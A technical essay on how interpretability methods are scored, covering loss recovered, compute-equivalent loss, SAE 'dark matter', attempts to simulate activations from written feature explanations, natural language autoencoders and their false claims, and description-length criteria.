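This problem arose in practice with causal scrubbing. A researcher hypothesises which parts of a model matter for some behaviour and what each computes. If a part only computes whether a text has as many opening brackets as closing ones, its activation on one text should be interchangeable with its activation on any other text that has the same answer. The method makes these swaps throughout the model, and resamples freely the activations of parts that don't matter under the hypothesis. If the loss stays low, the hypothesis is consistent with the model's behaviour.

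The score has the familiar form:

% loss recovered = (L_random − L_scrubbed) / (L_random − L_original)

where L_scrubbed is the loss after the swaps and L_random is the loss when the model's outputs are shuffled, so that each is scored against the correct answer for some other input. The shuffle corresponds to the hypothesis that the model's outputs have nothing to do with its inputs, which is what somebody with no explanation would have to propose. This makes it a principled zero for an explanation. It is also a very lenient one, since a confident model loses heavily when its answers go to the wrong questions.

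Redwood acknowledges in an appendix that the shuffled loss is higher than the loss from a calibrated guess made with no information. It calls the percentage "not very meaningful as a fraction" and treats it as an aid for comparing losses. The percentage can also exceed 100% or fall below zero.

One of Redwood's experiments explained a small transformer that classifies sequences of brackets as balanced or unbalanced. Their final hypothesis recovered 72% of the loss, which sounds respectable, but the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22 nats. Since 26% of the sequences were balanced, a constant guess of 26% has a loss of

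−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573

The scrubbed model therefore predicted worse than a constant guess. If the original model's loss was close to zero, the shuffled loss must have been about 4.4 nats, and the constant guess would have recovered 87% of the loss.

The hypothesis may still be informative. A classifier's outputs can be informative even when its loss is very high, if it is far too confident, and the swaps don't change the model's confidence. Fitting a simple correction that rescales and shifts the scrubbed model's outputs would probably bring the loss well below 0.573. The corrected loss seems a better test than the original percentage, because an uninformative hypothesis couldn't beat the constant guess even after the correction. Without such a test, the 72% is not enough to support the hypothesis.

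### Translating loss into training compute

The loss with an SAE's reconstruction in place can be compared with the loss of other language models instead of the loss under ablation. Gao and colleagues estimate that training a model to the same loss as GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstruction in place would take about 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss when measured against zero ablation. If zeroing the residual stream added 10 nats, for example, the unrecovered 1.8% would be 0.18 nats, and large language models need much more training to lower their loss by that much.

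Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) give enough detail in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* to show how the two scales differ. They trained a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and split its weight matrices into about 10,000 active components. The model needs an average of 205 of these per token. They then ran the model with various sets of components switched on and, for each set, found the point in training at which the original model had the same loss. They call this measure "pretraining compute recovered".

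The last column of the table below converts the losses into loss recovered, using the loss from a uniform guess over the model's 50,277 tokens (10.83 nats) as the 0% point. Zeroing a residual stream may produce a higher loss than this.

| Components switched on | Loss (nats) | Training compute recovered | Loss recovered against a uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% | 100% |
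| All components | 2.72 | 82.4% | 99.9% |
| Important ones, with the rest partly on at random | 2.84 | 26.9% | 98.4% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% | 97.2% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% | 96.2% |

Between 8% and 82% of training, each doubling of compute lowered this model's loss by about 0.09 nats. The seemingly small difference between 96.2% and 99.9% on the last scale therefore corresponds to a tenfold difference in compute.

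Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their method compares well with the GPT-4 result, because it recovers between 8% and 27% of the compute while replacing all the model's weight matrices except those that convert tokens to vectors and back, rather than one layer's activations. The 27% figure is generous for this comparison because many unneeded components are left partly on. The rows that use only the important components are closer to what a sparse dictionary does, and they range from 8% to 12%, which is still good for a whole model, though a tiny one.

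The comparison also assumes that both models used their training compute about equally well. A model trained far past the point of efficient returns spends much of its compute on tiny improvements in loss, so a small rise in loss corresponds to a much earlier point in its training. In addition, a model stopped partway through training is usually worse than one whose whole training schedule was planned for that amount of compute. A freshly trained model could therefore probably match a given loss with less compute than the original model's training curve suggests, which would make the percentages in the table somewhat too high.

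Compute-equivalent loss is harder to calculate than loss recovered. Loss recovered needs one model and three forward passes, whereas converting loss to compute requires either saved losses from the model's training or a family of smaller models, and the fitted curves must be quite precise. Outsiders studying an openly released model may have neither the saved losses nor the smaller models. The conversion takes little extra work for a laboratory that already has the smaller models, and training them takes little compute compared with training the large one.

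Scores are also hard to compare between sites. Splicing in an SAE usually does little damage at an attention layer. It does more at an MLP and the most in the residual stream. Suppose that removing an MLP left a model with the loss it had at 30% of its training compute. An SAE for that MLP that scored 60% would look much better than a residual-stream SAE that scored 10%, even though an SAE that output only zeros at the MLP would score 30%. Rescaling corrects for this by counting the ablation as 0%, which gives the MLP SAE a score of (60 − 30)/(100 − 30), or 43%. Rescaled scores are more comparable between sites, but they again depend on the choice of ablation.

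For the residual stream, where ablation destroys nearly all of the model's performance, the compute figure seems clearly more informative than loss recovered. For a single MLP or attention layer, it is probably best to report the raw losses, as Rajamanoharan and colleagues did for their gated SAEs, so that readers can recompute the score with a different baseline.

Like loss recovered, the compute figure measures how accurate the model remains, not how much of its behaviour survives.

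### A dictionary built from known features

The baselines so far set the bottom of the scale, and the unaltered model sets the top. Perfect reconstruction is a demanding standard for a sparse dictionary, and nobody knows how close a dictionary with only a few active features could get. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) provides a more realistic reference point for one task, using a good dictionary built by hand.

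In the task, GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier research had worked out which attention heads the model uses for this and what information they pass on. That information consists of three attributes of the sentence: the name that appears once (IO), the name that is repeated (S), and which of the two comes first (Pos).

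Makelov and colleagues gave each value of each attribute its own direction. The direction for "the name that appears once is Mary" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. The reconstruction for a sentence p is

a(p) ≈ average activation + u_IO(p) + u_S(p) + u_Pos(p)

where each u is the direction for the value that the attribute has in p. Every activation thus uses exactly three features, and their meanings are known in advance.

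They scored this dictionary and various SAEs in two ways, both based on the difference between the logits of the two names, which averages about 3.3 in the unaltered model. The sufficiency score is the share of this difference that remains when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. Its 0% point needs no ablation, because a logit difference of zero means that the model gives the two names equal probability.

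The second score, necessity, tests whether anything useful is left in the reconstruction error:

necessity = 1 − |m_error − m_mean| / |m_original − m_mean|

Here m is the average logit difference, m_mean is its value under mean ablation, and m_error is its value when the activation is replaced by the mean plus the SAE's error. If m_original is 3.3, m_mean is 0.3 and m_error is 0.9, then the error alone restores 0.6 of the 3.0 that the ablation removed, and necessity is 80%. The mean is over sentences of this one type, so it keeps their grammar and removes the names.

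The hand-built dictionary and standard SAEs trained on activations from the task did well on both scores. Standard SAEs trained on general web text did not, so a dictionary trained on general text can miss much of what the model needs for a particular task.

A further test revealed differences among the dictionaries that had passed. Makelov and colleagues edited the activations, for example to change "Mary" to another name, by removing one feature and adding another. They then checked whether the model gave the same answer as with the real activation for the changed sentence. Standard task-trained SAEs did much worse than the hand-built dictionary, while gated and TopK SAEs came close to it. SAEs whose feature directions stayed at their random starting values did much worse, so learning the directions helped. Without the hand-built dictionary, it would be hard to know whether the standard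 SAEs failed because of flaws in the SAEs or because two features are too few for such an edit.

The hand-built dictionary isn't a strict upper limit, since an SAE might find structure that the three attributes miss. Makelov and colleagues tried other sets of attributes and found none that worked better, but their sentences all follow a few templates, and they relied on earlier research into this exact task to choose the attributes. Nobody has a list of the relevant attributes for ordinary text, so the approach can't provide a reference point for a whole model's loss.

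### The missing share and "dark matter"

Some loss remains unrecovered whichever baseline is used. One explanation is that the dictionary is too small to include many rare features. In Anthropic's July 2024 updates, Chris Olah describes a dictionary of 13 million features for a Claude model. It has features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude also has information about small coffee shops and street intersections there. Olah estimates that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such places, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, each much rarer.

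Olah compares these features to dark matter, which astronomers can't see but can detect by its influence. Dictionary learning finds the most common features first. Better methods find rarer ones, but features below some frequency may be impossible to find in practice, because a feature must appear many times in the training data for a dictionary to learn it. The note is explicitly preliminary, and one city is weak evidence for an estimate.

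If the estimate is right, the 13 million features would be at most 1% of all features, though they could still account for most of the loss. If contributions were again proportional to one over rank, the top 13 million of 1.3 billion features would make up about 79% of the total contribution. The remaining 21% would be spread over almost 1.3 billion features, so each further percentage point would take tens of millions more features on average. The tail also seems to grow with the model. Gao and colleagues found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error with the same number of active features.

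Researchers now use "dark matter" for several quantities, and Shi and colleagues warn against treating them as interchangeable. One is the share of activation variance that a dictionary leaves unexplained, which was at most 35% for three dictionaries trained on Claude 3 Sonnet. Another is the share of influence in an attribution graph that comes from error nodes, which was 39% in the example from Anthropic's 18-layer model. A third is the share of prompts for which researchers found no satisfying explanation. This would be about three-quarters for Anthropic's researchers, who judged that their graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. None of these figures can be converted into a percentage of loss.

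The long tail may not explain all of the remaining error. When Gao and colleagues fitted a curve to the reconstruction error of their GPT-4 SAEs, they needed a constant term of 0.09, meaning that about 9% of the variance would remain however much compute went into the SAE. If missing features were the only problem, the error should keep shrinking towards zero as dictionaries grow. Gao and colleagues suggest that activations may also contain unstructured noise, which no dictionary of sparse features could capture efficiently.

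*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* tries to separate these two kinds of error by splitting an SAE's error into the part that a linear function of the activation can predict and the rest. It puts the predictable part at about half, but the values range from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. Each value is an unweighted average over the coordinates of the error vector, so a coordinate that barely varies counts as much as one that varies a lot.

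In the middle layers of two Gemma 2 models, the predictable part of the SAE error shrank as dictionaries grew, while the rest stayed roughly constant. This would be expected if the predictable part contains the features that small dictionaries miss and the rest contains something else. Results from training a new SAE on each part also support this reading. The SAE trained on the unpredictable part left 59% of that part's variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. However, these differences are small and come from the errors of a single SAE.

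The unpredictable part also affects the model's behaviour, since both parts raised the loss roughly in proportion to their size. A slower but more accurate method of choosing feature strengths reduced the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but left the unpredictable part almost unchanged.

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the fitted curve for the unexplained share of variance is

unexplained share ≈ 0.186 + 2.708 × (number of features)^(−0.317)

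This gives about 31% for 16,000 features and 22% for a million. No dictionary on this curve would get below 18.6%, however large. That limit is extrapolated beyond the dictionaries anyone has trained. Shi and colleagues stress that it describes one fitted method, so a different kind of decomposition might get below it.

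## Whether current explanations can stand in for real activations

Replacing real activations with predictions made from written explanations adds to the dictionary's own error. Results for single neurons were discouraging, because most of their explanations had ablation scores near zero. Researchers at EleutherAI have tried the substitution on whole layers in two studies. In one, it almost completely destroyed the performance of Google's Gemma 2 9B. In the other, Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, did about as badly with predicted activations as with the layer's MLP removed.

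### How many active features a model needs

The Gemma study used an SAE with about 131,000 features, of which around 50 are active on a typical token. Full substitution failed badly, so the researchers split the problem into three tasks and tested each separately: identifying the active features, identifying the inactive ones, and predicting how strong the active ones are.

EleutherAI also tested how many active features a simulator would have to find. They ran 100 passages of 64 tokens through the model, spliced in reconstructions that used only some of the active features, and compared the output with the original model's. With the strongest fifth, or about ten features per token, KL divergence was of the same order of magnitude as with the full SAE. When they picked features at random, they needed most of them to get that close. A divergence of the same order of magnitude can still be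 several times higher, and EleutherAI warns that the model's performance would probably suffer significantly.

A simulator can therefore miss many features without much harm, as long as it finds the strongest ones.

### Identifying the active features

The main simulator was Llama 3.1 8B. For each 32-token passage, it received explanations of all the features active on the last token and of 1,000 randomly chosen inactive features, and predicted whether each feature was active on that token. One set of explanations was based on the passages that activated each feature most strongly, and another on passages sampled across the feature's full range of activation strengths.

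| Simulator and explanations | Sensitivity | F1 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, strongest passages | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, strongest passages, after finetuning | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full range | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, full range | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full range, with detection scores | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, full range, with fuzzing scores | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.84 |

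AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen active feature gets a higher predicted probability of being active than a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing would give 0.5.

With the better explanations, the simulator found 42% of the active features on average. It did better on strongly active features, but when it missed some of the strongest, KL divergence could exceed 10 nats even if it had found more than half of the active features. At 10 nats, the altered model's probabilities for the tokens that the original model favours are about 22,000 times too low, on geometric average. The test was also lenient, because the researchers used the true strengths of the features that the simulator found and left out its false positives.

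Using a simulator almost nine times larger raised sensitivity only from 0.42 to 0.44. Finetuning the smaller simulator to predict active features made it more specific but less sensitive. Its AUC barely changed, so the finetuning seems mostly to have made it predict "inactive" more often.

The biggest improvement came from telling the simulator how good each explanation was. Each explanation already had a detection score, which measures how well a language model can use the explanation to pick out passages that activate the feature, and a fuzzing score, which does the same for highlighted tokens. Adding either score to the prompt raised sensitivity to almost 0.6 without reducing specificity. However, the scores are computed from real activations, so they give the simulator information that the text of the explanations doesn't contain.

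### Why 90% specificity is far too low

The simulator correctly identified about 90% of the inactive features. That would be respectable if active and inactive features were about equally common, but only one feature in 2,600 is active on a given token. Precision, the share of features predicted active that really are, depends on how many there are of each:

precision = (sensitivity × active) / [sensitivity × active + (1 − specificity) × inactive]

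With 131,000 features, 50 of them active, a sensitivity of 0.42 gives 21 correct predictions per token. The number of false ones depends on the specificity:

| Specificity | Features correctly predicted active | Features wrongly predicted active | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 21 | 13,095 | 0.16% |
| 99% | 21 | 1,310 | 1.6% |
| 99.9% | 21 | 131 | 14% |
| 99.99% | 21 | 13 | 62% |

At 90% specificity, the reconstruction would contain more than 600 wrong features for every right one. EleutherAI estimates that a usable simulator would need a specificity of 99.9% to 99.99%. The F1 scores of about 0.24 overstate performance on the whole dictionary because they come from a test with only 1,000 inactive features. With the same error rates on the whole dictionary, F1 would be about 0.003.

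Accepting only confident predictions does not fix this. About 50 features should be active, but counting a feature as active when the simulator gives it a probability of at least 50% leaves about 9,000, including 40% of the truly active ones. Raising the threshold to 99.9% still leaves about 170, almost none of which are active. Keeping only the 50 or so most confident predictions usually leaves no truly active features.

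The AUC of 0.82 helps explain why. It means that an active feature ranks, on average, below 18% of the inactive ones, which is about 23,600 features in a dictionary of this size.

The wrong predictions might do less harm if they were near misses, such as one base64 feature in place of another. EleutherAI checked for this by pairing the predicted features with the truly active ones to maximise the average similarity of their directions. Near misses would have made that similarity higher than the rate of exact hits implied. It wasn't higher, so most of the errors don't seem to be harmless substitutions.

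### Predicting the strengths

For the third task, the simulator received only features that were active and rated each one's strength from 0 to 9. The ratings had a correlation of 0.16 with the true strengths, or 0.21 when the explanations were written from the strongest passages. Even a correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in strength. Correlations with each strength's rank among the feature's own activations were lower, at about 0.1.

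Correlations reported elsewhere are often much higher, such as the 0.43 that Li and colleagues found for published labels of Llama features. Their test included tokens on which the feature is inactive, so a simulator's score partly reflects how well it tells active tokens from inactive ones. On active tokens alone, the explanation helps little in predicting how strongly the feature activates, because a label such as "Arabic script" doesn't indicate strength.

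### Rewriting one layer of Pythia

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, from January 2025, attempted all three tasks at once. EleutherAI chose Pythia 160M, a small open model, and trained a transcoder to imitate the MLP in its sixth layer. The transcoder has 32,768 features and computes

f(x) = W_2 TopK(W_1 x + b_1) + W_skip x + b_2

where x is the MLP's input and TopK keeps the 32 largest values and sets the rest to zero. The columns of W_2 are the feature directions. The term W_skip x sends part of the input straight to the output without passing through any feature, so no explanation covers it. Since the experiment replaces only the encoder, this term presumably stays exact, which should help the explanations a little.

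An automated pipeline wrote a one-sentence explanation for every feature. For the last token of each test passage, Llama 3 8B then read the passage and one explanation and rated how strongly the feature should be active, from 0 to 9. The researchers didn't simply take the most likely rating. They recorded the probability p(k) that Llama gave to each rating k and computed the expected rating:

r = Σ k × p(k)

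If Llama assigns 90% probability to a rating of 0, 6% to a 3 and 4% to a 7, the expected rating is 0.46. A feature that is very probably inactive still gets a positive prediction, and there are more than 32,000 features. With these raw predictions, the model performed as if it had barely been trained.

To correct this, the researchers used quantile normalisation, which gives each feature's predictions the same distribution as its real strengths:

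predicted strength = F_true⁻¹(F_pred(r))

F_pred(r) is the share of the simulator's ratings for that feature that are no higher than r. F_true⁻¹ gives the real strength at the same position in the feature's true distribution. With 32 of 32,768 features active at a time, the average feature is active on about one token in a thousand. Quantile normalisation therefore sets its predicted strength to zero on all but the highest-rated thousandth of tokens. A rating at the 99.95th percentile, in the middle of that thousandth, becomes the feature's median positive strength. Normalisation doesn't change the order of the ratings, so if the simulator rates the wrong tokens highest, those tokens still get the positive strengths.

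After normalisation, the researchers kept the 32 largest predicted strengths for each token and set the rest to zero, as the transcoder does. They multiplied the remaining strengths by the feature directions, replaced the MLP's output in Pythia with the result, and measured the loss on 10,000 passages.

Using the transcoder with its exact feature activations raised the loss to that of a Pythia checkpoint trained on 25% of the data. Replacing all the activations with predictions from the written explanations raised it further, to that of a checkpoint trained on 10% to 15%. Setting the MLP's output to zero had about the same effect, so the written explanations scored about 0% on the explanation-score scale, where 0% is the result of removing the layer.

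The paper also replaced only some of the features' activations with predicted ones and left the rest exact. Replacing the features with the best detection scores gave a slightly lower loss than zeroing the same share of the transcoder, but replacing randomly chosen features gave a higher loss than zeroing.

The explanations had little room to succeed in this test. Judged by the checkpoints, Pythia with the transcoder alone did about as well as it had after a quarter of its training, and with the MLP removed it did about as well as after an eighth. Even perfect explanations could therefore have improved on removal by only about one doubling of training. These figures are rough because the loss on the test passages didn't fall steadily as training went on. The paper reports the median size of the change in loss because the loss on a few passages changed enormously, and an average could look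 different.

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with an SAE on the residual stream of the same layer and got similar results. This seems worse for the explanations. Zeroing the residual stream does far more damage than zeroing one MLP, so a method that does little better than zeroing it has preserved very little.

### What caused the failure

*Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* attributes the problem mainly to explanations that are not specific enough. In the Pythia study, specificity averaged only about 80%, which would mean more than 6,500 false positives per token. Quantile normalisation removes most of these, but it also sets many correctly predicted features to zero. Part of the cause may be that the explainer sees passages on which a feature is active and summarises what they have in common, which doesn't require it to state where the feature stops being active.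 The paper suggests showing it pairs of very similar features, so that it has to describe the difference.

In both studies, explanations with higher detection scores gave better sensitivity and specificity, so some explanations are much more usable than others. These results don't settle whether the bad ones are badly written or belong to features that are hard to describe.

The second possible cause is a weak simulator. The result for Llama 3.1 70B counts against this, since a much larger simulator was only slightly more sensitive. But both simulators date from 2024, so repeating the Gemma test with a current model and the same explanations would be informative. If specificity stayed near 90%, the simulator could hardly be the main problem.

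The calibration sample was too small. The researchers could compute true strengths on 10 million tokens, but they had simulated ratings for only 10,000 passages, which took about 327 million predictions. For a feature that is active on one token in a thousand, this leaves around ten ratings that should stay above zero, and the feature's calibration depends on those ten. With a sample of 1,000 passages, the loss was much worse. When the researchers instead matched the predictions to the distribution of true strengths on the test passages, the rewritten model did better than the model with the MLP zeroed. This matching uses information that a simulator wouldn't have, so the result isn't a fair score for the explanations, but it suggests that the ratings contain useful information and that a larger sample might have lifted the score above zero. A larger sample wouldn't have fixed the ranking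 errors, which the AUC measures.

Many features may also have a consistent meaning that doesn't fit in a sentence. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, describe their earlier substitution results as "mostly negative" and question whether an interpretable feature must have a meaning that can be stated briefly. They propose a test without explanations, in which a rater sees five short passages, four that activate a feature and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. On 105 features of a small language model, people were right 64% of the time, and 78% when the passages came from the feature's strongest activations. Accuracy was above 80% for a third of the features and below 30% for only one in seven.

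This is evidence that examples can convey a pattern that nobody has put into words. But the raters were the two researchers themselves, and finding one intruder among five passages is far easier than picking 50 active features out of 131,000. A more direct test would give the simulator example passages instead of a one-sentence explanation, then substitute its predictions for the real activations. If these predictions did much better than those made from explanations, the sentence would be the main limit on the simulator's performance.

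Vague explanations seem to be the best-supported cause, and poor calibration seems to have made the Pythia result somewhat worse than it had to be. Writing sufficiently precise explanations would be difficult, however. At 99.99% specificity, an explanation can wrongly suggest activity on only one in 10,000 inactive tokens, which is unusually precise for a sentence on any subject.

### Turning activations into text and back

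Later work has mostly dropped the dictionary. One language model writes a description of a whole activation, and another rebuilds the activation from that description instead of predicting thousands of separate feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed this method at Anthropic and call the pair of models a natural language autoencoder (NLA) in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*.

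Both models start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes up to about 500 tokens of text. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the text, and a learned linear map turns its internal state at the last token into a guess at the original activation. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning with the negative squared error of the guess as its reward.

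Before this joint training, both models are trained on summaries that Claude wrote of the text leading up to each activation. At that stage, the reconstructions explained 30% to 40% of the variance in the activations. After joint training, they explained 60% to 80% for NLAs on three Claude models, and 71%, up from 38%, for an NLA on Gemma-3-27B.

These figures are in the same range as those for SAEs. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) reports that an openly released NLA for Qwen3.6-27B explains about 75% of the variance on new text, compared with 69% for an SAE trained for the paper. The comparison is rough, because the SAE was trained on only 250 million tokens and the error for NLAs is typically measured after rescaling every activation to a length of one.

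EleutherAI's simulator failed to predict activations it hadn't seen, using explanations written in advance. NLA results don't show that language models have solved this problem, because the verbaliser sees each activation and writes a new text for it. A good NLA shows that about 500 tokens of text can carry most of an activation from one model to another, but it doesn't produce a fixed list of explanations that would let somebody predict what the model will compute on the next passage.

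Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the quality of an NLA's reconstructions as variance explained rather than loss recovered, so their numbers can't be compared with EleutherAI's losses. Variance explained is a squared-error measure, so it doesn't show how well the model would run on the reconstructions. Measuring loss recovered would mean splicing the NLA's reconstructions into the model on every token of ordinary text.

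In one experiment, Claude was completing a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it", and the verbaliser's text for the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit details to mouse details, rebuilt an activation from the edited text, scaled it to the original's length and replaced the original with it at that single token. With an NLA at the layer where earlier work had located the rhyme planning, Claude Haiku 3.5 consistently ended the couplet with "mouse". In Claude Opus 4.6, the replacement had no effect on the rhyme.

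A gentler intervention worked on Opus about half the time. The researchers rebuilt activations from both the original and edited text, then added a scaled copy of the difference to the real activation. This is an easier test, because errors common to both reconstructions cancel and the real activation stays in place. Together, the results are decent evidence that the text can contain information the model uses. However, they cover one token of one prompt and provide little evidence about how a model would run if every activation in a layer came from text.

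Slava Chalnev independently arrived at nearly the same method. *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* applies it to a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, with 128-token descriptions, and reports an average cosine similarity of about 0.8 (an angle of about 37 degrees) between the original and rebuilt activations. Chalnev calls the text "very lossy". On two-digit arithmetic problems, a linear probe could read the first digit of the answer from the activation every time, but the descriptions contained that digit in only 52% of cases and never gave the exact answer.

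The descriptions also tended to keep the structure of a passage but change its details. For a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, one description had Sarah giving away marbles.

### Accurate reconstructions from false statements

Details like these are usually wrong. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, trained NLAs on three open models and reached about 75% variance explained. They then had a language model split each text into claims and check them against the passage that the activation came from. Between 78% and 84% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted. For four NLAs that Anthropic released, the range was 76% to 93%. In one case, the singer's real name in the passage was Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the names in the NLA's text were Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell.

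The count may be somewhat too strict, because a claim about what the model is computing can be true even if nothing in the passage supports it. The NLA's texts were still informative, since a separate language model that read only the text for a passage could pick that passage's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

In two studies, false claims in the explanations did not become less common as reconstruction improved, but the findings differ on whether they became more common. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant throughout training, while Lek and colleagues found that it rose as reconstruction improved.

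A reconstructor can recover an activation well from false text, because the text only has to lead it to the right region of activation space. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, call this the difference between identifying an activation and describing it. For example, "Somebody's real name is Kristopher Ellis" identifies a passage about a stage name quite well, although the name is wrong.

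*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) found that false details in an explanation barely increase reconstruction error. The reconstructed activation differed from the true one by 22 degrees on average. Swapping in the text for a different activation added almost 24 degrees to that error, and the correct text gave the lower error in all 320 comparisons. Swapping in a fluent text with one or more claims made false added only 0.06 degrees, and the correct text gave the lower error in just 56% to 64% of comparisons, where chance is 50%.

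Small falsehoods barely change the score because the reconstruction's existing error is so large. Changing one token of the text moved the reconstruction by 1.6 degrees, almost at right angles to its existing error of 22 degrees. By Pythagoras, which is accurate enough for angles this small, the new error is √(22² + 1.6²), or 22.06 degrees. A much more accurate reconstructor might therefore be better at detecting small falsehoods.

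Some evidence favours the NLAs. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues deleted claims one at a time, removing true ones hurt the reconstruction more than removing false ones, although the difference was noisy. Paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French reduced the variance explained only slightly, so the reconstructor isn't relying on a code hidden in the exact wording. But the plausibility of the text seems to depend heavily on where training starts. Lek and colleagues cite work by Zhang and Turner in which NLAs with different starting points reached similar reconstruction accuracy while their explanations differed in plausibility.

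Squared error can also fail to reward text that is true and informative. If activations and guesses all have length one, the best guess from a given text has an expected squared error of

2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the text. Lek and colleagues give an example with four equally likely activations, pointing up, down, left and right. Their average is zero, so the error is 2. A text that correctly rules out up and down leaves left and right, whose average is also zero, and the error is still 2. The text has halved the possibilities and earned nothing. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and has it remove the noise, so narrowing the possibilities does help. It kept much of the gain in usefulness while limiting the growth in false claims.

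Better reconstruction also doesn't always make the text more useful to a reader. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every phrasing of the question, the model was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the document, so the descriptions brought out information that the model has but doesn't readily report. Every ability they tested improved over the first 100 training steps. After that, the descriptions became less informative about a book's period and about the methods the model uses in mathematics problems, even as reconstruction kept improving.

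## Whether a high loss score shows that the features explain the model

Activations predicted from written explanations have done badly so far, but reconstructions that use the exact feature strengths often recover more than 95% of the loss. Researchers disagree about how much such a score proves. One reason for doubt is that a "dictionary" which copies every activation unchanged would recover 100% of the loss without explaining anything about the model.

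### Charging for complexity

To rule out copying, a score has to penalise complexity, usually through sparsity, meaning how few features are active. Copying an activation of 768 numbers takes all 768, whereas an SAE might use 65 active features, a much shorter list for a person to read. This is another reason to compare dictionaries at equal numbers of active features.

A dictionary can be sparse and reconstruct every activation perfectly but still be just a lookup table. It could have one feature for every possible passage, and each feature's direction could be the activation that the model computes at the end of that passage. Only one feature would then be active on each token. The penalty therefore has to depend on the size of the dictionary as well as on sparsity.

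In 2023, Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to identify the best dictionary. They first tried the total information needed to specify both the autoencoder and the data, hoping that the best dictionary would minimise it. This looked promising because, in earlier Anthropic experiments on artificial data, a related measure had a turning point at the correct number of features. On a real transformer, however, total information didn't generally track how interpretable the features seemed. A dictionary with hundreds of active features per token and a small error could score better than a sparser one with a larger error. They found no satisfactory replacement and relied on several rough indicators, including reading the features by hand.

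### Description length

In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) returned to the idea by treating an SAE as a code for sending messages. The sender and the receiver share a dictionary. For each token, the sender transmits which features are active and how strongly, and the receiver rebuilds the activation. The description length is the number of bits sent. The sender has to send the dictionary only once, so over a large body of text it adds a negligible number of bits per token.

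The method first fixes how much error is acceptable, measured either by squared error or by the rise in the model's loss. Among dictionaries that meet this standard, it prefers the one with the shortest description. An upper bound on the length per token is roughly

description length ≲ L0 × (B + log₂ D)

where L0 is the number of active features, B is the number of bits used for each strength, and D is the size of the dictionary. Naming one feature out of D takes log₂ D bits, so a larger dictionary makes each active feature more expensive.

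The table applies this to GPT-2 small with seven bits per number. Sending the activation directly needs no feature names, so it takes 7 × 768 bits.

| Code | Numbers sent per token | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation sent directly | 768 | none | 5,376 |
| Published SAE | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One feature for every 128-token passage | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for the lookup table, apparently because they multiplied B by log₂ D instead of adding them. The SAE has the shortest code with either figure. The comparison somewhat favours the SAE, because it explains only 93% of the variance while the other two codes are treated as exact.

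They also trained SAEs of various sizes on images of handwritten digits, all with about the same reconstruction error. Small dictionaries learned dots and fragments, and very large ones learned whole digits that resembled particular training images. The dictionary with the shortest description learned pen strokes that appear in several digits, which is probably the decomposition a person would choose.

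Description length can also help decide when to split features. Suppose two features, A and B, are each active on 10% of tokens. A dictionary could instead have three features: "A only", "B only" and "both". Splitting always lowers the average number of active features, so a sparsity penalty always favours it, but it shortens the description only when A and B occur together often enough. If A and B are independent, splitting reduces the average number of active features from 0.20 to 0.19 but lengthens the description from 0.938 to 0.954 bits per token. If they occur together on 9% of tokens, splitting shortens the description from 0.938 to 0.598 bits per token.

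A short description can be hard to read, as a compressed file is. Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore also require that people can understand each feature separately, so that the explanation of a set of features is the sum of the individual explanations. Their formula doesn't test this, because it counts the bits needed for the feature strengths, and a dictionary would get the same score if its labels were wrong.

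### Compact proofs

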